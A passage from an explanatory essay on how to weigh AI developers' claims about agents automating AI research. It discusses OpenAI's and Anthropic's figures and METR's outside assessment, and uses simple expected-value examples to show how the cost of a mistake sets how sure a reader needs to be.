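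None of this shows how much faster the research went, either. Researchers ran more experiments each in August than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, and there was no comparison group without agents. In a survey of 101 people, reported by The Rundown AI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This suggests that researchers value the agents highly, but people can misjudge how much AI saves them, as Microsoft's copilot users did. Researchers interviewed for the same report also complained of "AI slop".

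Figures from other developers don't settle the matter, because they measure different things. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that number. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders examined internal evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI's intern claim has had less outside scrutiny than that.

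OpenAI's claim is probably true as OpenAI defined it. The announcement itself added little evidence, and the success rates added more, partly because OpenAI included the unflattering 25%. But those rates don't suggest that a company could replace a junior researcher with an agent and leave it unsupervised. Agents that finish nearly half of such tasks unaided are already valuable, so it would also be wrong to dismiss the claim because OpenAI graded its own results.

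OpenAI could make its next claim, that it will have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, much easier to judge. It could ask outsiders to choose 200 research tasks that take a person two to four days, set a required success rate in advance, and have the same people grade the work of agents and human researchers without knowing which did it.

### What each mistake costs

How sure a reader needs to be depends on what they will do with the claim. Suppose a company hears that AI can now find and exploit flaws in its software. It can spend $1 million on faster patching, which would prevent a $20 million loss if the claim is true. If p is the probability that the claim is true, patching is worthwhile when

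p × $20 million > $1 million

which means when p is above 5%. Even the 53% from a bare announcement is ample. People who dismissed Mythos as marketing risked making this mistake, and would have put off repairs that they turned out to need.

Now suppose a vendor says its AI SOC agent is good enough to replace the night shift. Dismissing the night shift would save $1 million a year if the claim is true and lead to a $20 million breach if it is false. The company should do it only when

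p × $1 million > (1 − p) × $20 million

which requires p to be above about 95%. The 90% that followed a good test is not enough. A reader can therefore take a claim seriously enough to prepare for it without trusting it enough to depend on it.

The harm from misjudging a claim is harder to measure in money when it falls on other people. If a government believes a false safety claim, the victims may include people who never used the model. If it rejects a true one, the public may wait longer for a useful medical or scientific tool. Rejecting every safety claim would also leave developers who have done careful work with nothing to gain by proving it. Disbelieving capability claims can be just as harmful. A government that had planned around the researchers' median forecast for mathematics would have expected another 28 years to prepare.

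Companies can often buy more evidence before making a choice that is hard to reverse. The company with the night shift could run the agent alongside its staff for three months and stage attacks that the vendor hasn't seen. This would cost about $250,000 in salaries. If this second test were as informative as the first and independent of it, a pass would raise the company's belief from 90% to 99%, and a failure would return it to 50%.
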